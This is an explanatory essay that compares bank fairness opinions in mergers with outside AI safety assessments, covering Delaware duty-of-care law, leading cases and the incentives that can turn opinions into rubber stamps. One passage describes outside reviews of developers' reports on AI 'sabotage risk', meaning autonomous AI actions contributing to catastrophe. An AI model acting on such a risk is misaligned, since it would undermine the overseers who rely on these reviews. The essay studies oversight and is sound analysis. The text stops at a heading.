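# Fairness opinions and outside AI safety assessments: evidence of care or procedural cover?

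## What are fairness opinions and outside AI safety assessments?

A fairness opinion is a letter in which a paid financial adviser, usually an investment bank, tells a company's board of directors that the price in a deal is fair from a financial point of view. Boards buy these letters before selling a company, and sometimes before buying one. An outside safety assessment is a review of an AI model, or of its developer's safety practices, by a body other than the developer. Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now take part in such reviews. In both settings, a decision-maker obtains a document from an outside expert around the time of a decision that could harm other people, which raises the question of whether the document serves to inform the decision or to defend it afterwards.

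Courts and researchers have examined fairness opinions for four decades, and critics have long called many of them rubber stamps. Outside AI safety assessments are much newer, and lawmakers are still deciding what legal weight to give them.

### Boards, fiduciaries and the duty of care

Stockholders own a corporation and elect a board of directors, which manages the business or oversees the executives who do. Directors are fiduciaries, which roughly means, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (MoFo), that they must act for someone else's benefit in everything their relationship covers. They owe the corporation and its stockholders a duty of loyalty, which bars them from putting their own interests first, and a duty of care.

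The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the important facts they can reasonably obtain, and to deliberate properly before they vote. Most of the law on this duty comes from Delaware, the legal home of more than half of US public companies. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, lists what Delaware courts generally consider: how much time the directors had, what information they reviewed, how critically they reviewed it, and whether they sought expert financial or legal advice. A fairness opinion bears most directly on the last of these.

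Delaware courts typically find a breach of the duty of care only where directors were grossly negligent, meaning they departed drastically from what a careful fiduciary would do. According to the guide, this standard is lenient because sensible stockholders want directors to take honest risks without being deterred by fear of a lawsuit.

The business judgment rule underlies this standard. It is the courts' presumption that informed, disinterested directors acting in good faith decided properly. While the presumption holds, a judge will not second-guess the merits of a decision, even if it turned out badly. Suppose a board sells a company for $50 a share and a year later the business looks to be worth $80. A stockholder who sues cannot win just by proving the higher value. The stockholder has to show that the directors did not inform themselves, had a conflict of interest, or acted in bad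 faith. Because the dispute is then about the process rather than the price, a document that records a good process is useful to directors even if they learned nothing from reading it.

### What a fairness opinion contains

The customer for a fairness opinion is usually the board of the company being sold, or a committee of that board. A study by Darren Kisgen and colleagues, reported in Davidoff's *Fairness Opinions* (2006), found that about 80 percent of target companies in deals announced between 1994 and 2003 received a fairness opinion, compared with 37 percent of buyers. No statute or regulation requires one. According to *Fairness Opinions* (2007), a notice from FINRA, the body that oversees US broker-dealers, these opinions became common after *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 case in which Delaware's Supreme Court faulted a board for approving a merger without adequate information about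 the company's value.

An investment bank usually writes the fairness opinion, and it is often the same bank that is advising on the deal. Its bankers normally give the opinion orally when the board meets to consider the deal, then confirm it in a letter of two or three pages. Most of the letter consists of assumptions and qualifications. According to Davidoff, the bank includes these to limit its own liability. The conclusion is one sentence near the end. When AT&T merged with a subsidiary of SBC Communications in 2005, Credit Suisse First Boston wrote that, "as of the date hereof", the exchange ratio (how many of the buyer's shares each AT&T share would bring) was "fair, from a financial point of view" to AT&T's stockholders.

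A fairness opinion places the price within a range that the bank considers fair. Unlike an appraisal, it does not name a single value for the company, and it generally offers no view on whether the price is the best that the board could get. In its letter, Credit Suisse expressly disclaimed any advice to stockholders on how to vote. The bank also assumed that the information it received was complete and accurate, and took no responsibility for checking it. Under the current US rule, FINRA's *5150. Fairness Opinions*, a bank whose letter will reach public stockholders must disclose whether it verified the information that the company supplied. It must also disclose any significant contingent fee, meaning pay that depends on the deal going through.

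The word "fair" has no agreed definition, which Davidoff calls "startling". It could mean the price an open auction would bring, the price independent parties would reach by bargaining, or the amount the company's assets would fetch in a liquidation. Banks seldom specify which they mean.

The real work is in the "board book", the set of calculations that the bankers bring to the meeting. A recent sale gives an idea of what such calculations look like. In Electronic Arts' *EA Announces Agreement to be Acquired* (2025), the video-game company announced that a group of investors, among them Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, would buy it for $210 a share in cash. Goldman Sachs advised the company and gave the opinion. After some stockholders sued over what they called missing information, the company published further details of the bank's analysis in Electronic Arts' *Current Report (Form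 8-K)* (2025). Three of the methods produced these ranges:

| Goldman Sachs's method | Value per share |
|---|---|
| Estimated future share values and dividends, using management's forecasts, converted to present value | $157 to $236 |
| Premiums that buyers paid in 179 large cash deals, applied to the last share price before the deal affected it ($168.32) | $203 to $255 |
| Premiums over the 52-week high in about 480 deals, applied to EA's own high ($179.01) | $163 to $218 |

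The agreed $210 falls inside all three ranges, but a bid of $169, hardly above the market price, would have fallen inside two of them. Much of the width comes from inputs that the bank has to choose. In a separate analysis of EA's future cash flows, Goldman used discount rates (the yearly rates used to convert future money into today's value) from 7.5 to 9.5 percent, and long-run growth rates from 2 to 3 percent. The standard formula for valuing cash flows that continue indefinitely divides next year's cash flow by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. A dollar of next year's cash flow is therefore worth 1 ÷ (0.095 − 0.02), or about $13, with the harshest inputs and about $22 with the most generous. Directors can learn something from numbers like these, particularly if a bid falls below every range, but not whether another buyer would have paid $230.

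Bloomberg's *Goldman Nabs Biggest-Ever Payday on EA as It Nears Deals Record* (2025) reported that Goldman would be paid $110 million for the whole assignment, including $10 million it collected when EA announced the deal.

### Three kinds of outside AI assessment

Outside AI safety assessments have no standard form like the fairness opinion's two-page letter with its one standard sentence. An assessor may report test scores, comment on a developer's argument, or list faults in a company's procedures, so readers who know only that an assessment took place can tell very little about what the assessor looked at. It helps to distinguish three kinds of assessment.

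In a **model test**, the assessor gives the model tasks and measures what it can do or how it behaves. METR, a research organisation that studies how far AI models can act on their own, runs many such tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and describes some of METR's evaluations as partnerships with developers. Each result applies to one model under particular test conditions. It doesn't show whether the developer protects the model from theft or what the developer's managers would do about a bad score.

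In one type of outside assessment, a reviewer checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, a document that sets out the dangerous capabilities the developer will watch for and the precautions it will take. A developer that promised little can easily pass such a review, unless the reviewer also judges whether the promises are adequate.

In a related kind of outside assessment, the developer writes a risk report and the reviewer looks for weaknesses in its argument. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible "sabotage risk", the danger that their autonomous actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions. METR (2026) reviewed a report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, again with unredacted access, and judged that Anthropic had in general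 represented its evidence clearly. Such a review falls short of an independent investigation, but it involves much more scrutiny than simply signing off on the report.

**Audits of the whole organisation.** In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. These audits would cover information security, how managers make safety decisions, and AI systems used only internally. They argue that a sound test of one component can mislead readers who take it as a verdict on the company, and that a model can cause harm without being released to the public.

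They also grade audits by how much confidence the findings deserve, on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". Audits at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors, while an audit at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they put the best existing practice at level one and considered levels three and four not yet feasible. METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went partway towards an organisational audit, but it covered only one area of risk, the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR described its access to non-public information as more direct, and its editorial independence as greater, than in previous outside evaluations.

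Outside AI assessments also differ from fairness opinions in timing. A fairness opinion is tied to a particular board meeting and vote, while an AI assessment has no such fixed moment. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments based on non-public information. They add that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. Fairness opinions can also go out of date, though the problem is milder. If circumstances change between the signing of a deal and the stockholders' vote, a board can ask for a "bring-down" opinion, which updates the first.

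### Safe harbor and procedural cover

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a party from liability if it follows a stated procedure. Delaware's corporate statute has a similar rule, which fully protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert the company chose with reasonable care. Procedural cover is the protection a document gives its buyer whether or not the document improved the decision. Cover can exist without a safe harbor, for example when a regulator closes a file on seeing that an audit took place. A safe harbor need not create cover if its conditions are strict enough to exclude careless work.

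Sellers and lawyers speak openly of both uses of a fairness opinion. Marshall Stevens' *Fairness Opinion Summary Guide* (2025), a valuation firm's brochure, lists among a letter's purposes a record of the analysis, written assurance for the fiduciary that the value is fair, and "tangible evidence that can be used in litigation". Patrick Leddy and Randall Walters, partners at the law firm Jones Day, advised boards in The Middle Market in 2005 to consider taking the opinion from an adviser with no other role in the deal, partly because this would make the document more likely to "provide the protection that directors want". The advice is sound for either use, because an adviser with no stake in the deal has less reason to skew the valuation and is also harder to attack in court.

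Suppose two boards receive the same fairness opinion. The directors on the first go through the board book, ask why the forecasts are so cautious, and send their negotiator back for a higher price. Those on the second listen for ten minutes and vote. The opinion is honest evidence of care for the first board, whose legal protection follows from what its directors did, but it is cover for the second. A court that asks only whether the board took expert advice will treat the two alike, so the protection a document gives its buyer does not show that anyone has abused it.

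People working on AI policy have raised the same worry. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department agency's study of AI accountability, quotes a warning from The Future Society, a policy organisation, about "liability-washing", in which companies commission external audits with the hidden aim of escaping liability. The agency also noted that audits and disclosures can give injured people the information they need to bring a case, so an assessment may hurt the developer that arranged it.

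"Safe harbor" can also mean legal protection for independent researchers who test AI models in good faith and might otherwise be sued for it. According to NTIA, a number of commenters on its study supported protecting researchers, and perhaps some auditors, while some doubted that AI companies should have a safe harbor for harms connected to their systems. Brundage and colleagues want protection for good-faith research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. Such protection makes it easier to find a model's faults, but it does not settle whether the developer is liable for the harm those faults cause.

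If a careless safety assessment would protect a developer before a court or regulator just as well as a careful one with the same favourable conclusion, then simply having the document protects the developer. This can happen only if someone with power over the developer gives the assessment legal weight but cannot or will not examine how the assessor reached the result. A developer that can also choose its assessor and narrow the scope will find a careless assessment easier to obtain.

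## How does a fairness opinion protect the directors who commission it?

Delaware law gives directors several protections besides the fairness opinion, so how much the letter adds depends on the deal and on who is suing whom. Boards buy these letters largely because of Smith v. Van Gorkom, a 1985 Delaware case in which the directors had not obtained one.

### The sale of Trans Union

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on the sale of Trans Union, a public company that earned most of its money leasing railcars. In September 1980 its chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who was nearing retirement, suggested to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially, that Pritzker buy the company for $55 a share. The shares were trading at about $38. Van Gorkom had not worked out what Trans Union was worth. He had picked $55 and asked the company's controller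 whether a buyer who borrowed most of that price could repay the debt within five years, largely from Trans Union's own cash flow. The controller said that $50 million to $80 million would still be outstanding after that time.

Pritzker wanted a decision within three days. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday, September 20, and told almost none of the directors what it was about. He spoke for twenty minutes. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study, and Van Gorkom had not read it himself. He did not mention that he had proposed the price, or how he had arrived at it. The chief financial officer, Donald Romans, who had heard of the deal that morning, told the board that $55 could count as fair, but only at the low end of his range. Van Gorkom had not invited Salomon Brothers, the company's investment bank. Several directors said a lawyer advised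 them that stockholders might sue if the board refused the offer, and that the law did not require a fairness opinion.

The board approved the sale after about two hours. Neither Van Gorkom nor the other directors had read the agreement when he signed it that evening at a party he was giving for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera.

The court held, by three votes to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent. The majority emphasized that no director had asked Romans why he put $55 at the bottom of his range, whether they could see his study, or whether his department could value the company in the 36 hours that remained. If asked, he would presumably have said that his figures were rough, and that he had been testing whether a debt-financed purchase was feasible rather than estimating what the shares were worth.

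In their defence, the directors pointed to the premium of $17 a share, about 45 percent over the market price. But they had long believed that the market undervalued Trans Union, and a large premium over a price that is too low is weak evidence of value. They also argued that the market had tested the deal, since no rival completed a better one in the following months. The majority answered that the agreement had made a real test almost impossible. The agreement originally barred Trans Union from seeking other offers, and the board approved later amendments without seeing them. General Electric's credit arm was prepared to offer $2 to $5 a share more, but Pritzker refused to give it the extra time it needed.

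Justice McNeilly, dissenting, thought the majority had badly underrated the directors. The five outside directors had 78 years of combined experience as chief executives, and that summer the board had reviewed a five-year forecast and a consultants' study of the whole business that took 18 months to prepare. These are good reasons to think the directors understood Trans Union. But none of them had ever valued the company as a whole or considered selling it, and the majority would not accept experience as a substitute for information about its value.

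The court never found that $55 was too low. It sent the case back for a trial judge to determine what the shares had been worth on September 20, with the directors liable for any excess over $55. Van Gorkom had put the price of the whole company at $690 million, which implies about 12.5 million shares at $55 each, so every dollar of excess could have cost the directors up to $12.5 million. The parties settled for $23.5 million.

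### Why boards buy opinions that the law does not require

The majority made clear that the law did not require a fairness opinion or any other outside valuation. It noted that insiders often have better information than outsiders, and that directors may rely on their own managers' valuation if it has a sound basis. A day and a half of proper work by Romans's department might have been enough.

Boards began buying opinions anyway. After *Van Gorkom*, they knew that they needed valuation information before selling a company, but not how much would satisfy a judge. A bank's presentation gave them a valuation, a written record and someone to question in one meeting. The company paid the bank, whereas the directors would have been personally liable for a judgment. Insurers sharply raised the price of directors' liability cover, according to H2O's online casebook *The Duty of Care*, which describes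 *Van Gorkom* as the one case in which Delaware courts imposed damages on disinterested directors for a breach of the duty of care.

Delaware's legislature responded in 1986 with section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation*. It lets a company include a charter clause that removes directors' personal liability for damages when they breach the duty of care. These exculpation clauses are now standard in public companies. They cannot remove liability for disloyalty, acts in bad faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, unlawful dividends, or deals from which a director drew an improper personal benefit.

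If a board repeated Trans Union's Saturday meeting today, its directors would owe no damages, with or without a fairness opinion, as long as the charter had an exculpation clause and they had no conflict of interest and did not act in bad faith. According to the casebook, it is doubtful that a Delaware court would impose liability on those facts even without the clause. A fairness opinion therefore adds little protection against damages for an independent director in an ordinary sale.

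A fairness opinion is more useful against other risks. An exculpation clause only covers damages, so a judge can still delay or block a deal. Stockholders may also accuse directors of bad faith, which the clause does not cover, and a record of expert advice helps directors answer that accusation. The clause is weaker for officers, the executives who run the company. Before 2022 it could not cover them at all. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Authorizes 102(b)(7) Exculpation of Senior Officers* (2022), stockholders in merger cases could pursue officers after a court had dismissed the same claims against directors.

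*Closing Delaware's Liability Donut Hole* (2023) recounts that the legislature then extended the section to officers, but only in direct suits, in which stockholders sue over their own losses. Officers can still be held liable in derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. Claims that a company overpaid for an acquisition are usually derivative, because the loss falls on the company.

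### What directors must show to rely on an expert

Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* fully protects directors who rely on an expert, subject to three conditions.

To be protected, directors must rely on the opinion in good faith, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) calls the most important and trickiest requirement. A director who knows that managers lowered the forecasts to make a bid look generous cannot rely in good faith on a valuation built on those forecasts. The *Van Gorkom* majority also refused to protect "blind" reliance. It held that a report must bear on the board's decision, which ruled out Romans's remark about his price range because he had never tried to value the company.

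To be protected, directors must reasonably believe that the bank is competent in the matter on which it advises. An investment bank is plainly competent to value a business, but if its bankers also assure the board that competition authorities will approve the merger, directors have to consider whether bankers are the right people to ask.

The expert must be selected with reasonable care, but the statute allows someone other than the board to make the choice on the company's behalf. Directors still have reason to ask about the bank's experience and any business it does with the other side of the deal.

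The Court of Chancery, the Delaware trial court that hears most of these disputes, has also imposed a limit that the statute does not mention, allowing the defence only to disinterested directors in duty of care cases. Uebler (2010), in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, argued that this was a mistake. He wrote that a director with a stake in a deal can still act honestly and should not have to guarantee that an expert's advice is correct. He conceded that the court might legitimately worry about protecting fiduciaries who had profited from an unfair deal.

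That limit matters because a court can review a conflicted deal under a much stricter standard, called entire fairness. The defendants then usually have to prove that they dealt fairly and that the price was fair, and the judge examines the price directly. A fairness opinion is still evidence under this standard, but the judge can disagree with it.

### Six ways to defeat reliance on an expert

In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court explained how a stockholder could overcome section 141(e). Disney hired Michael Ovitz as president in 1995, after its board took advice on his contract from a pay expert, Graef Crystal. Ovitz left after barely a year with a package that the stockholders put at more than $140 million. Crystal later admitted that nobody had calculated the cost of dismissing Ovitz early, and said he wished they had.

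The court presumed that the directors had properly relied on Crystal, and held that his regrets did not rebut the presumption. A stockholder would have to allege specific facts showing, for example, that:

- the directors did not in fact rely on the expert;
- they did not rely on the expert in good faith;
- they did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence;
- nobody took reasonable care in selecting the expert, and the directors were to blame for that;
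- the board overlooked something so obvious, important and easy to find out that it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said; or
- the decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

Most of these facts are known only inside the boardroom, and the stockholder has to allege them before being able to question witnesses under oath. From outside, the stockholder may struggle to tell a director who skimmed the board book from one who studied it closely. The presumption therefore gives a fairness opinion some of its value before any judge has examined how the directors used it.

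Disney's stockholders used their legal right to inspect company records and wrote a new complaint based on what they learned. In 2003 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the case proceed, holding that it needed a fuller factual record. The directors won after a trial in 2005 and again on appeal, but only after years of litigation about what they had done.

### Where the protection fails

In three disputes, a court condemned a deal even though the board had bought expert advice. In each, someone other than the directors paid most or all of the money.

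The Delaware Court of Chancery examined a purchase from a controlling stockholder in *In re Southern Peru Copper Corporation Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2011). Grupo México held about 54 percent of Southern Peru, a listed mining company. In 2004 it proposed selling Southern Peru its 99 percent stake in Minera, a private Mexican miner, for about $3.1 billion of Southern Peru's stock. The Southern Peru board set up a special committee of disinterested directors to evaluate the proposal, and the committee hired Goldman Sachs.

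Goldman's early work put Minera's value more than $1 billion below the asking price. The committee then turned to "relative valuation", its advisers' term for valuing both companies by the same method and comparing the results. It did not refuse the deal or insist on a lower price.

To use invented numbers, suppose a block of Southern Peru's shares would sell for $3 billion, but a cash-flow model values it at only $2 billion. If the same model also values Minera at $2 billion, the swap looks even. But Southern Peru would be giving up shares it could have sold for $3 billion and getting a business worth $2 billion. The judge, Leo Strine, compared this to treating gold as if it were silver and then trading it for silver.

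Goldman gave its fairness opinion, and the deal closed in 2005. By then, the shares that Southern Peru handed over were worth $3.75 billion.

Pillsbury's *In re Southern Peru Copper Corporation* observes that the committee appeared to have done everything expected of it. Its members were disinterested, it had separate financial and legal advisers, it asked for a fairness opinion, and a supermajority of stockholders approved the deal. Strine still held the deal unfair because he examined the price as well as the procedure. He first put damages at $1.263 billion, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Revisiting the Special Committee Process* (2011). Justia's summary of the appeal, *Americas Mining Corp. v. Theriault Southern Copper Corp* (2012), gives a later figure of $1.347 billion, or $2.0316 billion with interest. Grupo México was the controlling stockholder, and its side lost the appeal.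 The committee's members paid nothing, because the court had dismissed the claims against them before trial.

In *Del Monte* (2011), the problem was the adviser's conduct. Barclays advised the board of Del Monte, a food company, on its sale to a group led by the private-equity firm KKR for $19 a share, or about $5.3 billion including debt. Barclays had planned from early on to lend money to the buyers, and it quietly paired KKR with a rival bidder, although both firms had promised not to team up without the board's consent. The board later allowed Barclays to help finance the purchase, then paid a second bank $3 million for another fairness opinion to address the conflict.

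A new fairness opinion could not restore the competition between bidders that Barclays had weakened. The judge, Travis Laster, postponed the stockholder vote by 20 days and suspended the terms that protected KKR's bid, so that others could make offers. He also said that sections 102(b)(7) and 141(e) together made damages against the directors very unlikely. No one made a rival bid, and the case settled for $89.4 million, of which Barclays paid $23.7 million.

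Rural/Metro, an ambulance company, agreed in 2011 to sell itself to the private-equity firm Warburg Pincus for $17.25 a share. Its main adviser, RBC Capital Markets, hoped to earn fees by financing the buyer and to use its position with Rural/Metro to win a part in financing the purchase of a larger ambulance business. RBC did not tell the board how it was pursuing these fees. The directors first saw a valuation of the company on the night they approved the sale. In the hours before that meeting, RBC's bankers had changed their analysis in ways that made Warburg's price look better.

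Laster, who tried this case too, valued the shares at $21.42. The directors had settled before trial for $6.6 million and a second adviser, Moelis, for $5 million, so RBC was the only defendant left. Laster held RBC liable for aiding and abetting the directors' breach of duty and ordered it to pay about $76 million before interest. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment in *RBC Capital Markets v. Jervis* (2015). An exculpation clause protects directors and officers but not their advisers, so an adviser can owe damages for a breach even when the clause protects the directors from paying any.

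Liability for aiding and abetting gives banks a limited reason to be honest. It requires knowledge, and RBC had knowingly misled the board. A bank that does careless work in good faith does not face the same claim.

Directors can also suffer damage to their reputations, which no clause can repair. In the trial ruling, Laster publicly found that Rural/Metro's directors had breached their duties, even though they had already settled and he could order nothing further from them. That finding may matter more than the money to someone who sits on several boards. The law firm Skadden (2014) warned that a footnote in the ruling exposed a "zone of inadequate protection for conscientious directors" who rely on experts.

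### A stricter test for pension trustees

Trustees of employee pension plans also pay experts for valuations, and federal courts give those valuations less weight. The difference is clearest with employee stock ownership plans, which hold shares in the employees' company. The company is often private, so its shares have no market price, and the other party to the deal may be the company's owner or chief executive. Under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), trustees must act with the care and skill of a prudent person familiar with such matters.

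In *Donovan v. Cunningham* (1983), the trustees of one such plan had bought stock from the company's chairman at a price based on an appraisal more than a year old, and the company had not grown as the appraiser assumed. A federal appeals court held that the trustees had breached their duty, despite their good intentions, because they had not checked whether the appraiser's assumptions still held. An independent appraisal, the court wrote, "is not a magic wand" that fiduciaries can wave over a transaction. The *Van Gorkom* majority cited this case two years later, when it wrote that directors must assess information with a critical eye.

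In *Howard v. Shay* (1996), another federal appeals court set out what fiduciaries must do to rely on an expert. Former members of a stock plan had challenged the sale of the plan's shares to a party with ties to its fiduciaries. The court said fiduciaries must investigate the expert's qualifications, give the expert complete and accurate information, and make certain that relying on the advice is reasonably justified in the circumstances. They don't have to become valuation experts, but they must read the report, try to understand it, and question methods and assumptions that make no sense. If they still have doubts after talking to the expert, they should have a second firm review the work.

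| | Delaware directors without a conflict | Pension trustees under ERISA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | Gross negligence | The prudence of someone familiar with such matters |
| Who has to prove the case | The stockholder, against the business judgment rule | In a deal with an insider, the trustee, who must justify the price |
| Effect of an expert's valuation | Full protection for good-faith reliance | Evidence of a proper investigation, which the judge then examines |
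| Clause removing damages | Allowed, and standard | Void |

If one board studies a fairness opinion and another listens to the same opinion for ten minutes and votes, both would probably escape damages in Delaware. Under *Howard v. Shay*, trustees who acted like the second board would lose the valuation's protection, even if the expert had done excellent work.

The two bodies of law differ partly because they serve different purposes. Corporate law is lenient so that directors will take risks. A Delaware judge quoted by Uebler explained that directors own very little of a typical public company, so they gain little when a risky project succeeds, but each could owe the whole loss from a failed one if they were liable for negligence. Stockholders can also spread their money among many companies and sell their shares when they lose confidence. ERISA protects retirement savings. Members of a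 stock plan may have much of their savings in the company that also pays their wages, and they usually cannot sell when they like.

The gap also comes partly from comparing different kinds of deals. The leading pension cases involve insiders on the other side of the transaction, and Delaware courts were traditionally much stricter in that situation too. Strine closely examined what the Southern Peru committee's adviser had compared and why, an approach closer to *Howard v. Shay* than to *Brehm*.

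### The 2025 safe harbors

Delaware has since narrowed that stricter review. Section 144 of its corporate statute deals with transactions in which directors, officers or controlling stockholders have an interest. Rohrbacher, Zeberkiewicz and Uebler argued in *Finding Safe Harbor* (2008) that the original section was meant only to stop such transactions from being automatically voidable. Senate Bill 21, enacted on March 25, 2025, made the section much more powerful. Many saw the bill as an attempt to keep companies from leaving Delaware after a run of unwelcome court decisions, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

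If a deal meets the new conditions, a court can neither block it nor award damages on the ground that the conflict made it a breach of fiduciary duty. The conditions depend on who has the conflict:

| Type of deal | What brings it within the safe harbor |
|---|---|
| A director or officer has an interest | Informed approval by disinterested directors, or by a vote of disinterested stockholders |
| A controlling stockholder has an interest | Informed approval by a committee with power to negotiate and reject the deal, or a vote of disinterested stockholders on which the deal depends |
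| A controlling stockholder takes the company private | Both the committee's approval and the stockholder vote |

In every case the defendants can instead prove that the deal was fair. The committee must have at least two members, and the board must have found each of them disinterested. At a listed company, there is a "heightened" presumption that a director is disinterested if the director is not a party to the deal and the board has found the director independent under stock-exchange rules. A stockholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome that presumption.

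None of these routes requires a fairness opinion. But directors who approve a deal must act in good faith "and without gross negligence", which brings back the test from *Van Gorkom*. A bank's letter is obvious evidence on that point, and it could now protect the directors who commissioned it more than before. In a conflicted deal under the old law, a judge could read the opinion, reject it and decide what a fair price would have been. Under the new section, if the committee route applies and the directors were not grossly negligent, the judge need not consider the price.

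The Southern Peru committee would still have failed under the new section, which requires the power to negotiate and reject a deal, because the board had empowered it only to evaluate Grupo México's proposal. A committee with that power and the same confused analysis would be harder to challenge, because a stockholder would have to argue that accepting the "relative valuation" was grossly negligent, whereas Strine only had to find the deal unfair.

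Stockholders challenged the law, arguing that it unconstitutionally took power from the Court of Chancery. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected the challenge in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* on February 27, 2026, as Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments* reports. The court also upheld the provision that applies the new rules to past deals. That provision excludes lawsuits already pending on February 17, 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law*.

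The *Rutledge* ruling established that the legislature could create these safe harbors, but not how closely a committee must question its bankers to avoid gross negligence. Under the amended section, stockholders can still sue anyone who knowingly aids and abets a director's breach of duty, so a bank that misled a board as RBC did could be liable for damages.

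## Are fairness opinions rubber stamps?

A fairness opinion is a rubber stamp if the bank would have approved the deal whether or not the price was fair. Two law review articles explain how that could happen without any banker lying. Bebchuk and Kahan (1989), in *Fairness Opinions: How Fair Are They and What Can Be Done About It?*, traced the problem to banks' discretion in valuing companies and their incentives to use it to please managers. In 2006, Davidoff concluded that fairness opinions, as banks then prepared them, had "little meaning". Economists have since tested parts of this criticism using data from actual mergers, and their results support only some of it.

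### How a bank can honestly approve a low price

Bebchuk and Kahan noticed that banks use "fair" differently in friendly and hostile deals. In a friendly merger, a bank asks whether a reasonable board could accept the price. When managers are fighting off a hostile bid, it asks whether the company could get a better one. A bank can therefore call the same price "fair" when managers want to sell and "inadequate" when they don't. Carney's *Fairness Opinions: How Fair Are They and Why We Should Do Nothing About It* (1992) lists a case in which a bank valued a company at $45 a share in response to a hostile bid, then within a year declared $38.50 fair in a friendly sale. The company may have lost value in between, but the bank could have defended both figures under these two definitions even if it hadn't.

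Even bankers who agree on a definition of fairness have to choose their assumptions. If a company expects $100 million of cash flow next year, growing by 3 percent a year after that, the standard formula values it at $100 million ÷ (0.09 − 0.03), or $1,667 million, at a discount rate of 9 percent. The value falls to $1,429 million at 10 percent and $1,250 million at 11 percent. An offer of $1,300 million is well below the middle estimate but above the lowest, so the bank can call it fair. A range of two percentage points is not unusual, and Goldman Sachs used one that wide when it valued Electronic Arts.

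The bank also depends on its client for the forecasts. If the company's managers want the deal to go through, they can describe the future a little more gloomily. In this example, cutting the forecast for next year by a tenth has the following effect:

| Discount rate | Value if next year's cash flow is $100 million | Value if it is $90 million |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | $1,667 million | $1,500 million |
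| 10% | $1,429 million | $1,286 million |
| 11% | $1,250 million | $1,125 million |

With the lower forecast, the $1,300 million offer is also above the middle estimate, even though the bank has only used the client's numbers. Banks generally don't verify those numbers, and Bebchuk and Kahan doubted that a legal duty to supply accurate information would help much. Such a duty might stop outright lies, but not consistently cautious forecasts of next year's sales. They also found that managers sometimes tell the bank what to measure, for example by asking it to leave out what the company's assets would fetch in a liquidation.

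Valuation always involves judgment, but Davidoff argued that banks also frequently used techniques that fell short of best practice in finance. He wanted a quasi-public body to set standards for the analysis, and thought this would address conflicts of interest better than further disclosure. A banker who has to follow a published method has less room to favour a client.

As a more modest remedy, Bebchuk and Kahan proposed that courts give more weight to opinions that state a range of fair prices and show how far it moves when the assumptions change. Suppose reasonable estimates of a share's value run from $50 to $90, and the deal price is $55. A bank that only has to write "fair" can do so easily. If it has to publish its range, it can give $50 to $70, which shows stockholders that the price is near the bottom, or $45 to $65, and defend an estimate of $45 that few other analysts would accept.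 Companies now often publish such ranges in their merger documents, as Electronic Arts did, so an attentive stockholder can see more today than in 1989.

### Who pays the adviser, and who chooses it

Banks that are paid more if a deal closes have a reason to choose assumptions that make it look fair. When two Ohio power companies, Cleveland Electric and Toledo Edison, merged in the 1980s, Morgan Stanley stood to earn $3.794 million if the deal closed and $350,000 if it did not, according to Bebchuk and Kahan. More recent deals have followed the same pattern with larger fees. *How Do Multiple Regulators Regulate?* (Berger, Geoffroy and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the bank earned $1 million for the opinion and about $43 million for advising on the deal, with the $43 million payable only if the deal went through.

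Bankers reply that a percentage fee gives the seller's adviser a reason to push for a higher price. In Bebchuk and Kahan's example, the bank earns 0.1 percent of the price, so raising a bid from $100 million to $110 million brings it an extra $10,000, while losing the deal costs it $100,000. The bank therefore gains from holding out only if the risk of losing the deal is below roughly 10 percent. Stockholders might accept a much larger risk, especially if they would be content to keep their shares.

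A fixed fee reduces the conflict without removing it, because a completed merger brings the bank further work and an abandoned one does not. The bank also wants to be hired again. Managers choose the bank, and they hear quickly about one that blocked another company's deal. Bebchuk and Kahan thought this could influence a bank more than the fee in any single transaction. They added that it would affect a firm writing only fairness opinions the most, since a reputation for disagreeing with managers would ruin its whole business. This weakens the usual advice to hire a separate bank for the opinion. They still recommended it, because a separate bank has no deal of its own to protect, but they expected some bias to remain.

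In principle, concern for its reputation should discourage a bank from bias, since courts should give no weight to an opinion from a bank known for it. Bebchuk and Kahan saw little sign of this. When managers proposed to buy the food company Stokely-Van Camp for $55 a share, the bank Dillon Read called the price fair, and Quaker Oats then bought the company for $77. The higher bid does not prove that the opinion was dishonest, because Dillon Read never said that $55 was the best available price, and Quaker may have had its own reasons to pay more. But a federal appeals court later gave weight to another Dillon Read opinion and showed no sign of considering the Stokely episode. A bank can keep its credibility with judges as long as it avoids calling indefensible prices fair.

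### What an approval tells a reader

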